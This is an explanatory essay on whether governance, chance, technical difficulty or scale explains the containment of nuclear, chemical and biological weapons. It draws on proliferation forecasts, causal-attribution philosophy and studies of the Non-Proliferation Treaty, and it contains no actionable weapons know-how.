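# Whether governance, chance or scale determines the containment of weapons of mass destruction

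## The weapons, the meanings of containment and the proposed causes

Weapons of mass destruction are nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and any future technology that could kill on a comparable scale. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, though officials in the 1960s feared that many more would. Treaties ban chemical and biological weapons, but states and smaller groups have used both.

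Scholars disagree about why the record is as good as it is. Some credit treaties and pressure from the great powers. Others point to particular leaders and officers, to luck, or to the small number of people able to build such weapons. If inspections were the main cause, governments have a reason to fund more of them. The past eighty years are a poor guide to the future, however, if the main cause was luck.

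### The three kinds of weapon

A nuclear weapon explodes through a fission chain reaction, in which each splitting atom causes others to split. Only certain isotopes (variants of an element with different atomic weights) of uranium and plutonium can sustain such an explosion, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2021) on plutonium. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), writes that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material from them, plans its visits around a "significant quantity" of 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 within highly enriched uranium. George Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant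 Quantity"*, explained that this is the approximate amount at which the agency can no longer exclude the possibility of a bomb, allowing for processing losses, and not the minimum a bomb needs, as people often assume. The US Department of Energy uses half the IAEA's figure for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and member states would have to pay for the extra inspections.

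A chemical weapon harms through its toxicity. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* defines a toxic chemical as a weapon unless somebody makes or keeps it for a permitted use, in a type and quantity that fits that use. Chlorine and phosgene, which armies used in the First World War, are also ingredients of many commercial products, so inspectors cannot simply search for the substance as they would for plutonium. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, a post on a disarmament blog, adds that the wording is broad so that the ban also covers chemicals nobody has developed yet. Access therefore depends less on one scarce material than on skill, quantity, and somebody's willingness to use a civilian chemical as a weapon.

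A biological weapon spreads a disease-causing organism or a toxin to harm people, animals or plants. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) describes two parts, an agent and a means of delivery, in *Biological weapons*. Almost any disease-causing organism could serve as the agent, but Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, based on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists, found that development was slow and expensive, and rarely delivered what its backers expected, however much they spent. Living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, so the work depends heavily on specialised knowledge. In an earlier article with the same main title, Ouagrham-Gormley added management and organisation to the obstacles, and found that they held back South Africa's small programme and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo just as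 they did the large programmes. Secrecy also hinders development, because people who work in hiding share less of what they know.

Artificial intelligence may be weakening the barrier of expertise. General-purpose AI systems can supply some of the practical know-how usually gained only in a laboratory, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and some experts conclude that AI now makes chemical and biological weapons somewhat easier to develop than the internet alone does. But *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that knowledge has rarely been the only limit. An attacker also needs materials and an organisation, and must want the result. Terrorist groups with close ties to a local population depend on it for recruits and resources, and indiscriminate killing would put that support at risk.

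### Three meanings of containment

Containment of these weapons can mean that few states or groups hold them, that nobody uses them, or that no use of them has grown into a catastrophe for civilisation. Bostrom sets the threshold for such a catastrophe at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, which today would be more than a billion people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

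Chlorine shows how much the three outcomes can differ. Countries all over the world make and trade it for ordinary purposes, so nobody has contained its spread. Nobody has fully contained its use either. Armies released it in the First World War, and a century later, as The Trench recounts, the OPCW was investigating its use in an attack on the Syrian town of Douma. Yet chlorine has never come close to Bostrom's threshold, and it is hard to see how it could.

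Nuclear weapons are almost the opposite case. Few states have them and none has used them in war since 1945, but for decades the arsenals were large enough to wreck civilisation. Bostrom puts the peak at 70,000 warheads in 1986. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads a grant programme on nuclear risk, distinguished in the magazine Asterisk between "horizontal" spread to new states, which governments managed to limit, and "vertical" growth inside the states that already had the bomb, which they limited much less successfully. At the end of the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons between them.

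### The proposed causes

Governance means deliberate political coordination through treaties, inspections, export controls, alliances, sanctions, force and shared norms. In Robichaud's account of the nuclear case, alliances reduced the benefit of a bomb because a country protected by an ally had less need for its own, while inspections, sanctions and the threat of attack added to the drawbacks of pursuing one. He suspects that a global norm against acquiring the weapons mattered more than any of these. He also holds that most countries decided against a bomb after weighing the benefits and drawbacks. This makes it hard to separate governance from national choice, since a treaty or sanction that works does so by changing what a government would choose.

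Other explanations rest on particular people, such as a leader who ends a weapons programme or an officer who doubts an alarm. These are cases of contingency, meaning that the outcome depends on events or people that could easily have been different. Luck is a narrower term for a good outcome that comes from factors nobody involved controlled. If an officer correctly judges an alarm to be false, the judgement is not luck, but it may be luck that this officer was on duty instead of a more excitable colleague.

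A commenter on the online post *How good is humanity at coordination?* made a similar distinction using poker. Calling a player good implies that something about the player caused the past wins and will probably cause more, while calling the player lucky attributes the wins to chance and implies nothing about the next game. The post itself describes two camps that read the nuclear record in these two ways. One cites the near misses and reckless practices of the Cold War and concludes that humans probably cannot handle very dangerous technology, and the other cites the absence of any nuclear attack since 1945 and concludes that they can. One evening's winnings are weak evidence of a poker player's skill, and the nuclear record is likewise a single case, which only survivors can examine.

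Scale is the number of people or groups able to use a weapon, and it grows with population and wider access. Bostrom expects that some small fraction of people would choose any act, however destructive or self-defeating. He calls the few actors who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". If only a handful of governments can use a weapon, there may be no such actor among them, but there almost certainly is one if millions of people can. On this view, the good record owes much to how few actors have had the weapons, and less to their wisdom.

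Technical difficulty is another proposed cause, and the most confusing one, because it can be mistaken for any of the others. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Secrecy fails because other scientists soon rediscover the method. Governments become willing to ban the materials only after cities have burned, and by then people have hidden some away. Bostrom concludes, "We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard."

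Bostrom thus counts difficulty as luck. A supporter of treaties may count the same difficulty as governance when a state that could not have built a bomb signs a promise not to build one. Difficulty also keeps scale small, and it can look like restraint. *The Germy Paradox* (2019), a series on Eukaryote Writes Blog, includes the skills required, a taboo and the shadow of nuclear weapons among the possible reasons why nobody has used biological weapons in a major way since the Second World War, despite extensive programmes. The fact that nobody used the weapons is not enough to show which of these reasons is correct.

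### What it means for a cause to determine an outcome

To say that a cause determined an outcome is to say something about what would have happened without it. The philosopher Robert Northcott (2008), in *Weighted Explanations in History*, defines the strength of a cause C as a difference:

strength of C = E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W)

E is the level of the effect, or its probability if the effect is an event that either happens or does not. C₁ is the actual cause, C₀ is some alternative to it, and W is the background conditions, which must be the same in both terms. The comparison measures how much the level or probability of the effect changes when the actual cause is replaced by the alternative and everything else stays the same.

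The result depends on the choice of C₀. Northcott mentions the sanctions on Iraq. An analyst could compare them with no sanctions, milder sanctions or military action, and get a different strength each time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most states renounced nuclear weapons, presumably made more difference compared with no agreement than with separate promises between allies.

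Which cause matters most also depends on the exact wording of the question. Broad conditions such as alliances and the cost of enriched uranium probably explain most of why there are nine nuclear states and not forty, but one leader's decision may explain nearly all of why there are nine and not ten. Northcott uses this sort of reasoning against the view, common among Marxist historians, that deep structures always matter more than the choices of individual ministers.

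A correlation is weak evidence of what would have happened without the supposed cause. During London's cholera epidemic of 1849, infection rates were lower on higher ground because the water there was cleaner, while altitude itself had little effect. Similarly, if the states that sign a treaty against nuclear weapons are mostly ones that never wanted them, the treaty itself may have little to do with why they don't have them.

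For a danger that persists over time, the useful quantity is the hazard rate, the probability per year that a given catastrophe happens if it has not happened yet. Suppose the hazard of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year. The chance of avoiding it for 80 years is then 0.99^80, or about 45 per cent. If the hazard would have been 2 per cent without a certain treaty, the chance without the treaty would have been 0.98^80, or about 20 per cent, and the treaty's strength in Northcott's sense is 25 percentage points. These rates are only illustrations, and a real hazard would change from year to year. But since even a 2 per cent hazard leaves a one in five chance of avoiding nuclear war for 80 years, having avoided it cannot by itself prove that the risk was small.

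### Why percentage shares of credit may not exist

It may be impossible to divide the credit for containment between treaties and luck. The geneticist Richard Lewontin explained why in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006), an essay first published in 1974. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting the bricks he laid. But if one of them only prepares mortar while his partner sets the bricks in place, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick would not show who contributed more. Lewontin concluded that when causes interact to produce a single event, nobody can assign them quantities.

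Northcott accepts that causes interact but thinks their strengths can still be measured, as long as the measurements aren't expected to add up. He supposes that the probability of a Nazi government in Germany was 0.8 given mass unemployment, Hitler's charisma and widespread anti-Semitism together. It would have been 0.1 without the unemployment, 0.2 without the charisma and 0.3 without the anti-Semitism. Each cause's strength is the drop in probability without it, so the strengths are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. They sum to 1.8, more than the outcome's probability of 0.8, because each cause had most of its effect only when the others were present.

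A small cause can be as strong as a large one. If neither the British nor the Prussians alone could have beaten Napoleon at Waterloo, the two armies were equally strong causes of the victory, even if one had ten times as many men. By the same reasoning, on a particular night a single officer could matter as much as an alliance.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with disease. Beverly Levine explains in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (2006) that when analysts assign fractions of a disease to one risk factor at a time, the fractions usually sum to more than 100 per cent. Analysts can count the same heart attack twice if either better blood pressure or lower cholesterol would have prevented it. Some methods produce a total of exactly 100 per cent, including the one in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, but that method assigns its weights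 to classes of "causal pies", which are sets of causes that together are sufficient to produce the disease.

Levine's other warning, that the effect of removing a cause depends on how it is removed, seems more important for policy. A successful campaign on diet and exercise would reduce obesity, and so would widespread liposuction, but their effects on mortality would be very different. Likewise, nobody can intervene on luck as such. Governments can only change specific things, such as warning systems and launch procedures.

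Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute to Its Writing?*, go further than Levine and deny that causation between particular events comes in degrees. Philosophers have proposed many measures, which disagree, and there is no clear ground for choosing among them. When lightning starts a forest fire, the oxygen made a bigger difference by one measure, because no fire could have started without it, whereas a careless smoker might have started one without the lightning. By another measure the lightning contributed more, because it came much closer to being enough to cause the fire. They do find it plausible that types of cause differ in strength, as when smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity is. Even if causation between particular events has no degrees, one can still ask how much the probability of nuclear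 war would have changed without a given treaty or person, and evidence can narrow the answer.

### The order of the judgement

Technical difficulty has to come first, because treaties and leaders should get no credit for what physics and engineering prevented. The first step is to compare forecasts of spread with what happened. The next is to estimate what the Non-Proliferation Treaty and great-power pressure added, and then to ask when rival states can agree on limits at all. The chemical and biological bans offer a comparison, since they cover weapons with no equivalent of enriched uranium for inspectors to watch. Individual decisions come after that, followed by luck, which is hard to estimate before one knows what people and institutions controlled. Population and wider access come next, because it is unclear how much we can learn about a world with many able actors from the record of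 a world with few. The last topic is what to strengthen, which governments will probably have to decide while several of these causes remain uncertain.

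## Measuring the record: forecasts, outcomes and technical difficulty

### What forecasters expected

In 1960 it seemed that any country able to build a nuclear weapon would build one. In *The Race Against the H-Bomb*, a pamphlet published a month after France's first nuclear test, Healey (1960) wrote that none had so far resisted the temptation. Denis Healey, a Labour member of the British Parliament who later became defence minister, expected more than twenty countries to be physically able to build one within ten years. He described a political chain reaction. If more of Britain's European allies followed Britain and France, the Soviet Union could no longer refuse China the bomb, and once China had it, Japan, India and perhaps Indonesia would have to get it too.

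Healey drew on a study by the National Planning Association, an American research group that had ranked countries by their technical and industrial capacity. According to the study, eleven countries besides France could make a bomb within five years from their existing resources. Eight more could do so if they found more scientists, and another six if they also got industrial help.

President John F. Kennedy gave the best-known warning at a press conference in March 1963, when he said that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) reports that Kennedy relied on a secret study that his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a month earlier. McNamara named eight states that might acquire the weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He said many more might follow as the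 cost fell to between a half and a fifth of its 1963 level.

McNamara's study does not quite support Kennedy's number. Four states already had the bomb, so eight more would have made twelve rather than ten. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) records that Kennedy had also spoken of 10 to 20 nations in a campaign debate in 1960, well before McNamara wrote. Kennedy was also making a case for a ban on nuclear tests, as the Council for a Livable World, an American arms-control group, points out. His warning was conditional, since he feared ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four "unless we are successful" (Time, *Week of Mar. 29, 1963*).

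US intelligence agencies secretly concluded in June 1963 that nuclear weapons would not spread widely over the next ten years, even though more countries would become able to build them. Their conclusion appears in the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005), a collection of declassified documents. Some officials in the 1960s feared that there would be dozens of nuclear states and said so in public, but some of their colleagues privately thought this unlikely, so the familiar story that officials expected dozens is only partly right.

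Still, Yusuf's survey of forecasts from 1949 to 1964 found that an overwhelming majority, both secret and academic, treated further spread as inevitable. Independent experts were more pessimistic than the intelligence agencies. The British writers Leonard Beaton and John Maddox were more optimistic, arguing in 1962 that the right incentives could keep capable states from building nuclear weapons. Beaton changed his mind after China's first test in 1964, and in 1966 he suggested that there could be 32 nuclear states by 1995.

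India set off another wave of pessimism in May 1974, when it tested what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive. The CIA's *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (1975) listed ten more countries that "could conceivably" develop nuclear explosives by 1985: Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, Iran, Egypt and Spain. That wording is much weaker than a prediction, and the agency noted that the study was not its official position. Fred Iklé was more definite in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*. He told President Gerald Ford that South Korea was trying to develop nuclear weapons and could have a first capability in ten years, and that Taiwan would probably have one in five years.

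The table below compares four of these lists with what happened. The comparison favors the forecasters, because it counts a forecast as correct even if the state built its weapon long after the forecast date.

| Forecast | Candidates named | Candidates that ever built a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association, 1960 | 25, besides France | 3 (China, India, South Africa) |
| McNamara, 1963 | 8 | 4 (China, Israel, India, South Africa) |
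| Beaton, 1966 | 24 | 2 (Pakistan, South Africa) |
| CIA study, 1975 | 10 | 2 (Pakistan, South Africa) |

McNamara's forecast was the most accurate, but only China and Israel had built a weapon by 1973, the date he gave. The National Planning Association's list is the most instructive because it was based only on technical capacity. Two of the eleven countries the Association considered most capable built a bomb. Its full list of 25 countries did not include Israel, Pakistan or North Korea, which all have nuclear weapons today.

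Yusuf argues that the early forecasters erred by treating technology, rather than intent, as the driving force. McNamara's study allows a rough check on this because it estimated both how many years each country would need to build the bomb and how much it wanted one. Canada needed only one or two years, less than any other candidate except China, but its motivation was very low and it never built one. Leaving France aside, McNamara rated the motivation of only China, Israel and Egypt "moderate to high" or above, and China and Israel went on to build the bomb. Of the ten states he rated low or very low, only India built one, and he had noted that its motivation depended on what China did. These are guesses about a small number of countries, but the guesses about motive predicted who would build the bomb much better than the estimates of capability did.

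### Why the failed forecasts do not measure success

Northcott's formula measures the strength of a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without that cause. Kennedy's forecast of 25 nuclear states is only an opinion about what would have happened without government action, so the gap between it and today's nine should not be treated as the amount that governments achieved. If the forecast was too gloomy, treating the gap as their achievement gives them credit for preventing something that was never going to happen.

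A warning can also turn out wrong because people acted on it. The historian Francis Gavin thinks American alarm about nuclear weapons has been out of proportion to the danger, but in *How Dangerous?* (2020) he concedes that the costly policies this alarm produced might have prevented a disaster. He adds that this claim is hard to prove or disprove.

The agreement among so many forecasters does not help much either. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argued that American experts and policymakers shared a "proliferation paradigm", a common view of the nuclear past and future that shaped what they were able to notice. If Pelopidas is right, dozens of similar forecasts are closer to one piece of evidence than to dozens.

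The pace at which states acquired nuclear weapons gives a cruder baseline that does not depend on opinion. Seven states built a nuclear weapon between 1945 and 1974, about one every four years. Three have done so since (South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea), about one every seventeen years. At the earlier pace, another twelve or thirteen states would have built one by 2026, for a total of about twenty instead of ten. On this measure, the forecasters exaggerated a real trend, and something slowed it after the mid-1970s. However, seven cases are not many to draw a trend from, and the first few were great powers, which probably wanted the weapon most. The pace might have slowed anyway once they all had it.

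### Counting states, programmes and warheads

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Whether nine is a small number depends on which states belong in the comparison.

Fewer than 5 per cent of the world's just under 200 states have nuclear weapons. But most states never had the means to build them or any reason to try, so this figure makes containment look more successful than it was.

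A stricter comparison uses only the states that have considered acquiring nuclear weapons. More than 20 have done so since about 1970, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea have them today, according to *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026) from SWP, a German foreign-policy institute. That is under 15 per cent, or nearly 20 per cent if one includes South Africa, which built six weapons and later dismantled them.

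One could also compare the holders with all the states capable of building a nuclear weapon. Robichaud wrote in Asterisk that two dozen countries keep some nuclear latency, meaning they have the technical means to build a nuclear weapon but have not built one. Adding the nine holders makes about 33 capable states, of which roughly 27 per cent have the bomb. This is a less impressive record of containment than the twentieth of all states that have it, but still very far from Healey's claim that nobody resists.

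The result also depends on the starting date. A count from 1970 leaves out the first five nuclear powers and Israel, all of which succeeded. A count from 1945 includes them, but it must also include early candidates that gave up, such as Sweden, whose military ran a covert weapons research programme in the 1950s and 1960s.

"Considered" is a loose word, so it helps to distinguish between exploring, pursuing and acquiring a weapon. Australia was exploring, because it wanted nuclear reactors so that it would have the option of a weapon. South Korea was already pursuing one, if Iklé was right. Egypt is harder to classify. Lavoy writes that President Gamal Abdel Nasser threatened to develop nuclear weapons and asked the Soviet Union and China for some, but both refused, and Egypt abandoned the effort after losing the 1967 war.

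Even acquisition is hard to define precisely. India exploded a device in 1974 but declared itself a nuclear-weapon state only in 1998, so its date of acquisition can vary by 24 years depending on which event is counted. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet weapons on their soil when the Soviet Union collapsed, and gave them up. Including them raises the number of states that have ever had nuclear weapons from ten to thirteen, although none of them had built a weapon and all three later count as cases of restraint.

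These choices affect how common restraint appears. If countries that only explored a weapon are counted, restraint looks common, because a feasibility study is cheap and many governments that ordered one may never have been serious about building a bomb. Counting only determined pursuit leaves fewer cases, and a larger share of them end in a bomb.

Secret programmes make any count provisional. When US analysts wrote their first systematic estimate in 1957, they did not know that France had already taken the basic decisions to build a weapon. In 1964 they correctly gave India a better than even chance of going nuclear, but thought that Israel's leaders had "probably" not yet decided. The National Security Archive's *New Release Reports Country-by-Country Nuclear Capabilities, Fresh Data on Global Proliferation Trends* (2012) highlights the error about Israel. By 1966, India had been running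 a covert programme for more than ten years.

Later discoveries probably improve the record of containment more often than they worsen it. As archives open, historians should find more abandoned programmes than unknown bombs, because an arsenal is hard to hide for decades and a committee or laboratory project that came to nothing is easily forgotten. Each abandoned programme adds a case of restraint, though some of these cases will be too trivial to mean much.

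Counting warheads gives a very different result from counting nuclear states, because arsenals grew to about 70,000 while few new states acquired the bomb. For anyone concerned mainly with a catastrophe for civilisation, containment failed during those decades.

Bad forecasts may have contributed to the growth of nuclear arsenals. In 1957 US intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had only four. Yusuf found that forecasts of Soviet forces were consistently too high, and that they gave the American security establishment a reason to build a much larger arsenal than it needed for deterrence. Exaggerated fears about new nuclear states, by contrast, could prompt governments to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

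The two measures are diverging again. No state has joined the nine nuclear powers since North Korea. But SWP reports that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026 without a successor. China is rapidly building up its arsenal, and France has announced an increase in its own.

### The "easy nukes" thought experiment

How much of the record is due to the difficulty of building a bomb? Bostrom's argument that humanity was lucky in its physics begins with a real event. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard was so annoyed that he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom then changes one fact and supposes that glass, metal and a battery are enough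 to set one off.

Szilard sees the danger and wants to keep the discovery secret, so he has to persuade other physicists to stop publishing. Few will agree unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Meanwhile physics advances, and before long any inventive student could work it out.

Szilard goes to Albert Einstein, and together they warn President Franklin Roosevelt. In the real world this contributed to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bombs. In Bostrom's story the government tries to ban nuclear physics instead. It has to shut university departments and remove their staff without giving the reason. The dismissed physicists try to work out the secret, and some guess correctly. One shows off by telling a friend, another publishes because he opposes the ban, and a spy takes the secret abroad.

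Confiscating the materials comes too late and could never be complete. No civilisation can do without metal, and if a government banned glass, broken pieces would lie around for a long time.

Bostrom offers two endings. In the better one, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance, with police raids and summary executions for anyone who has banned materials. In the worse one, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can make them. The survivors remember how to make the weapons, so the danger returns as soon as they relearn how to make glass and generate electricity.

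The story works as a causal argument because it keeps governments and human motives as they were and changes only the physics. Both endings are ruinous, so it seems right that civilisation could hardly have survived the discovery of fission unless bombs were somewhat difficult to build. But the story compares the real world with an extreme alternative, and how much a cause matters depends on the comparison. If any government could have built a bomb within a year and no private group could, there might be dozens of nuclear states, with fewer but worse wars, or the great powers might have kept much tighter control over everyone else. It is hard to say whether civilisation would have survived. The thought experiment therefore shows that the bomb could not have been trivially easy to build, but not that difficulty is the reason there are nine nuclear states rather than thirty.

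It may have been luck that nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to build. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) estimates that electricity with the same energy as a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000, whereas the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 money. The expense of a bomb therefore has little to do with the energy in it, and the amount of energy did not rule out a cheap way to release it.

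Nielsen thinks there is a serious gap in the argument that if there were a trivially easy way to cause mass destruction, it would have happened by accident long ago and nobody would be here to discuss it. Accidents produce arrangements of matter at random, and even billions of years are enough to produce only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. People who understand the physics search deliberately, so the absence of such an accident is weak evidence about what they could find.

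### Why no private group has the bomb

As far as anyone knows, no group outside a government has ever had a nuclear weapon, and difficulty is the most natural explanation. Healey reported an estimate of $150 million for a country's first two bombs, starting from uranium mining. In 1963, US intelligence estimated that a small programme making two weapons a year would cost no more than $180 million, or a little under $1 billion in 2005 prices. A government could easily afford this, but hardly any private group could, and the group would also need a site, specialists and years of work.

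According to the estimate that Healey passed on, however, the cost might fall to $10 million for a country that had already accumulated enough plutonium in its power reactors. By this reckoning, the material accounts for more than nine-tenths of the cost. Technical difficulty can explain why no group has made its own plutonium or enriched uranium, but it does much less to explain why none has stolen or bought enough, since that depends on governments guarding what they have.

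Motive also matters. The CIA analyst of 1975 thought that any organisation able to get a nuclear weapon would have to be large and well organised, and that such organisations worry about public opinion, so they would be more likely to bargain with a bomb than to set it off. If so, technical difficulty limits the danger both by keeping the number of capable groups small and by tending to exclude the reckless ones, including most of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

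### Poor states that succeeded and capable states that abstained

Among governments, technical difficulty is a much poorer guide to who will build a bomb. In 1957 US analysts put China in the lowest group of candidates because of its technical limitations, and China tested a bomb seven years later. The bomb used enriched uranium, although all the American forecasts had been for plutonium. Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa later built bombs with modest means. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, later prime minister of Pakistan, said that his people would "eat grass or leaves" if necessary, and Robichaud thinks a country willing to make such sacrifices would succeed, given time and luck.

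Libya had plenty of money but did not build a nuclear weapon. American analysts judged it highly unlikely to have one within ten years because of poor leadership and a lack of coherent planning, according to the National Security Archive's *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates* (2013). Ouagrham-Gormley's research on biological weapons found the same obstacle, which money doesn't remove. Difficulty therefore explains some failures, but it is the difficulty of running a large technical organisation for many years, which the forecasters' measures of industrial capacity did not capture.

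Other governments can also raise or lower the difficulty. The Soviet Union helped China before withdrawing its support. According to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, the CIA came to believe in the late 1970s that China had given Pakistan information on weapons design. Egypt asked for help and did not get it. A good part of the obstacle was another government's refusal to help, so it would be odd to attribute all of the difficulty to lucky facts of physics.

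The strongest evidence against difficulty as a general explanation comes from the states that could have built a nuclear weapon but did not. In 1962 Beaton and Maddox estimated when each of ten countries would become able to build one. If difficulty decided which countries built one, those able to do so first should have been the most likely to. Canada came first, in 1957, so by their estimate Healey's claim was already false when he made it. Germany followed in 1965, Italy and Japan in 1966, Sweden in 1969, Switzerland in 1970 and Australia in 1971. None of these seven has built a nuclear weapon. The three that did were China and India, both with estimated dates of 1963 to 1965, and Israel. Israel's estimate was 1968 to 1971, near the bottom of the list, but it had a bomb by 1967.

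According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's*, analysts thought a Japanese bomb unlikely partly because of domestic opposition. They also thought a West German bomb unlikely because of limited resources, public opinion, its leaders' attitudes, inspections and agreements with allies. Of the West German reasons, only limited resources relates to the difficulty of building a bomb.

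A defender of the technical explanation could reply that latency is not the same as having a bomb. The CIA analyst stressed that a test explosion is only the first of several thresholds, and that a weapon an aircraft or missile can deliver costs far more. Perhaps Japan or Sweden would have built one if it had taken a week. That is probably true of some country, but I would not rely on it to explain the rich countries that abstained, because they spent much larger sums on conventional forces and could have afforded at least a small arsenal.

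Technical difficulty also lengthened the time every country needed to build a bomb. Iklé's memorandum put Taiwan about five years from a weapon and South Korea ten. In that time a programme can be discovered, a government can fall or change its mind, and an ally can offer protection or threaten to withdraw it. Neither Taiwan nor South Korea built a weapon, and while technical difficulty can explain why there was time to stop them, it cannot explain why they stopped.

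## Estimating what the Non-Proliferation Treaty and great-power pressure achieved

Many states that could have built a nuclear weapon did not, and the most common explanation is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Other policies worked alongside it in the same decades: the United States protected allies that might otherwise have wanted a bomb, exporters restricted what they sold, and governments punished or bombed some of the countries that tried to build one. The treaty mainly addresses the spread of nuclear weapons to new states, which is only one meaning of containment, and does little about their use.

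### The bargain and the inspections

SWP separates the treaty's "strategic core" from two promises that negotiators added during the talks. In the core, states without nuclear weapons agree to forgo them because they expect their neighbours and rivals to do the same, so that nobody falls behind. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) agree not to give the weapons to anyone else or help others build them. They benefit too, because the risk of escalation is easier to manage when few states have nuclear weapons, and because they keep more influence over allies that have none. The added promises are that states which forgo the bomb will benefit from civilian nuclear energy, and that the nuclear powers will work towards disarmament.

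Research cited by the historian James Cameron (2020) in *What History Can Teach* suggests that these added promises offered little. Members could go on working with non-members on civilian nuclear projects, and Washington was wary of cutting its help to important holdouts such as Brazil, so a country could stay outside the treaty and keep much of the benefit. The article on disarmament obliges the nuclear powers to pursue negotiations but not to conclude any. Many accounts nevertheless treat the promises as the nuclear powers' side of a bargain. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* describes an exchange between nuclear "haves" and "have-nots" that many of the have-nots thought unfair. Argentina called it "the disarmament of the disarmed". Enough non-nuclear states accepted these terms because they cared more about the security they would gain if other countries also gave up the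 bomb than about the added promises.

Members without nuclear weapons must also accept IAEA safeguards, which consist of inspections and accounting. For the first two decades, these mainly covered the material and sites that each government had declared. But members may enrich uranium and separate plutonium for civilian purposes, so a state can come very close to a bomb without breaking any rule, as Robichaud pointed out in Asterisk. A member can also leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*.

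Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". France, China, Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all refused to join.

### Why the members' record proves little

No state has built its first nuclear weapon while it was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty under safeguards, and only North Korea has ever left. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Africa all built theirs outside the treaty. But self-selection would have produced much the same record even if the treaty had no effect, because governments that wanted a bomb would have stayed out and the rest would have signed.

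Bressler's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, explains the problem using three hypothetical types of member. The first never wanted nuclear weapons and joins gladly, because it gives up nothing it wants and gains access to civilian nuclear technology. The second was planning to pursue a weapon but joins reluctantly, under pressure from its allies or for fear of becoming an outcast. Once it is a member, inspectors may discover a weapons programme and other states may punish it. The third joins under one government, but a later government wants the bomb. The new leaders could withdraw, but expelling the inspectors would reveal their plans to countries that might attack them.

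The treaty has no effect on countries that never wanted a bomb, but it may determine whether a reluctant member builds one. It also discourages leaders who regret that their country joined, because leaving is so conspicuous. The treaty's average effect therefore depends on how many members there are of each type, which nobody can count because all three appear in the data as members without a bomb. Reluctant members have a reason to pretend they were never interested, and some countries that really were uninterested attract suspicion anyway.

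An experiment would randomly assign countries to join the treaty or stay out and then compare the two groups, or it would rerun history without the treaty. Since neither is possible, Bressler suspects that what effect the treaty had may be a "fundamentally unidentified question", the econometricians Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke's term for one that no available data can settle.

There is some direct evidence that states interested in nuclear weapons also joined the treaty. Bressler's companion article for CSIS, *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, lists five members that secretly worked towards a weapon: Libya, Iran, Syria, North Korea and Iraq. The same cases show that signing the treaty was not enough to stop a determined government from trying.

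### What the statistical studies found

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed 13 quantitative studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Bressler reports that six found members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

This tally is hard to interpret. Self-selection should make the treaty look more effective than it is, so the seven studies that found no clear benefit are a problem for its supporters. But very few countries have ever built a bomb, and with so few cases a study can easily miss a real effect. The studies also analyse much the same history, so the thirteen together provide much less evidence than thirteen independent tests would.

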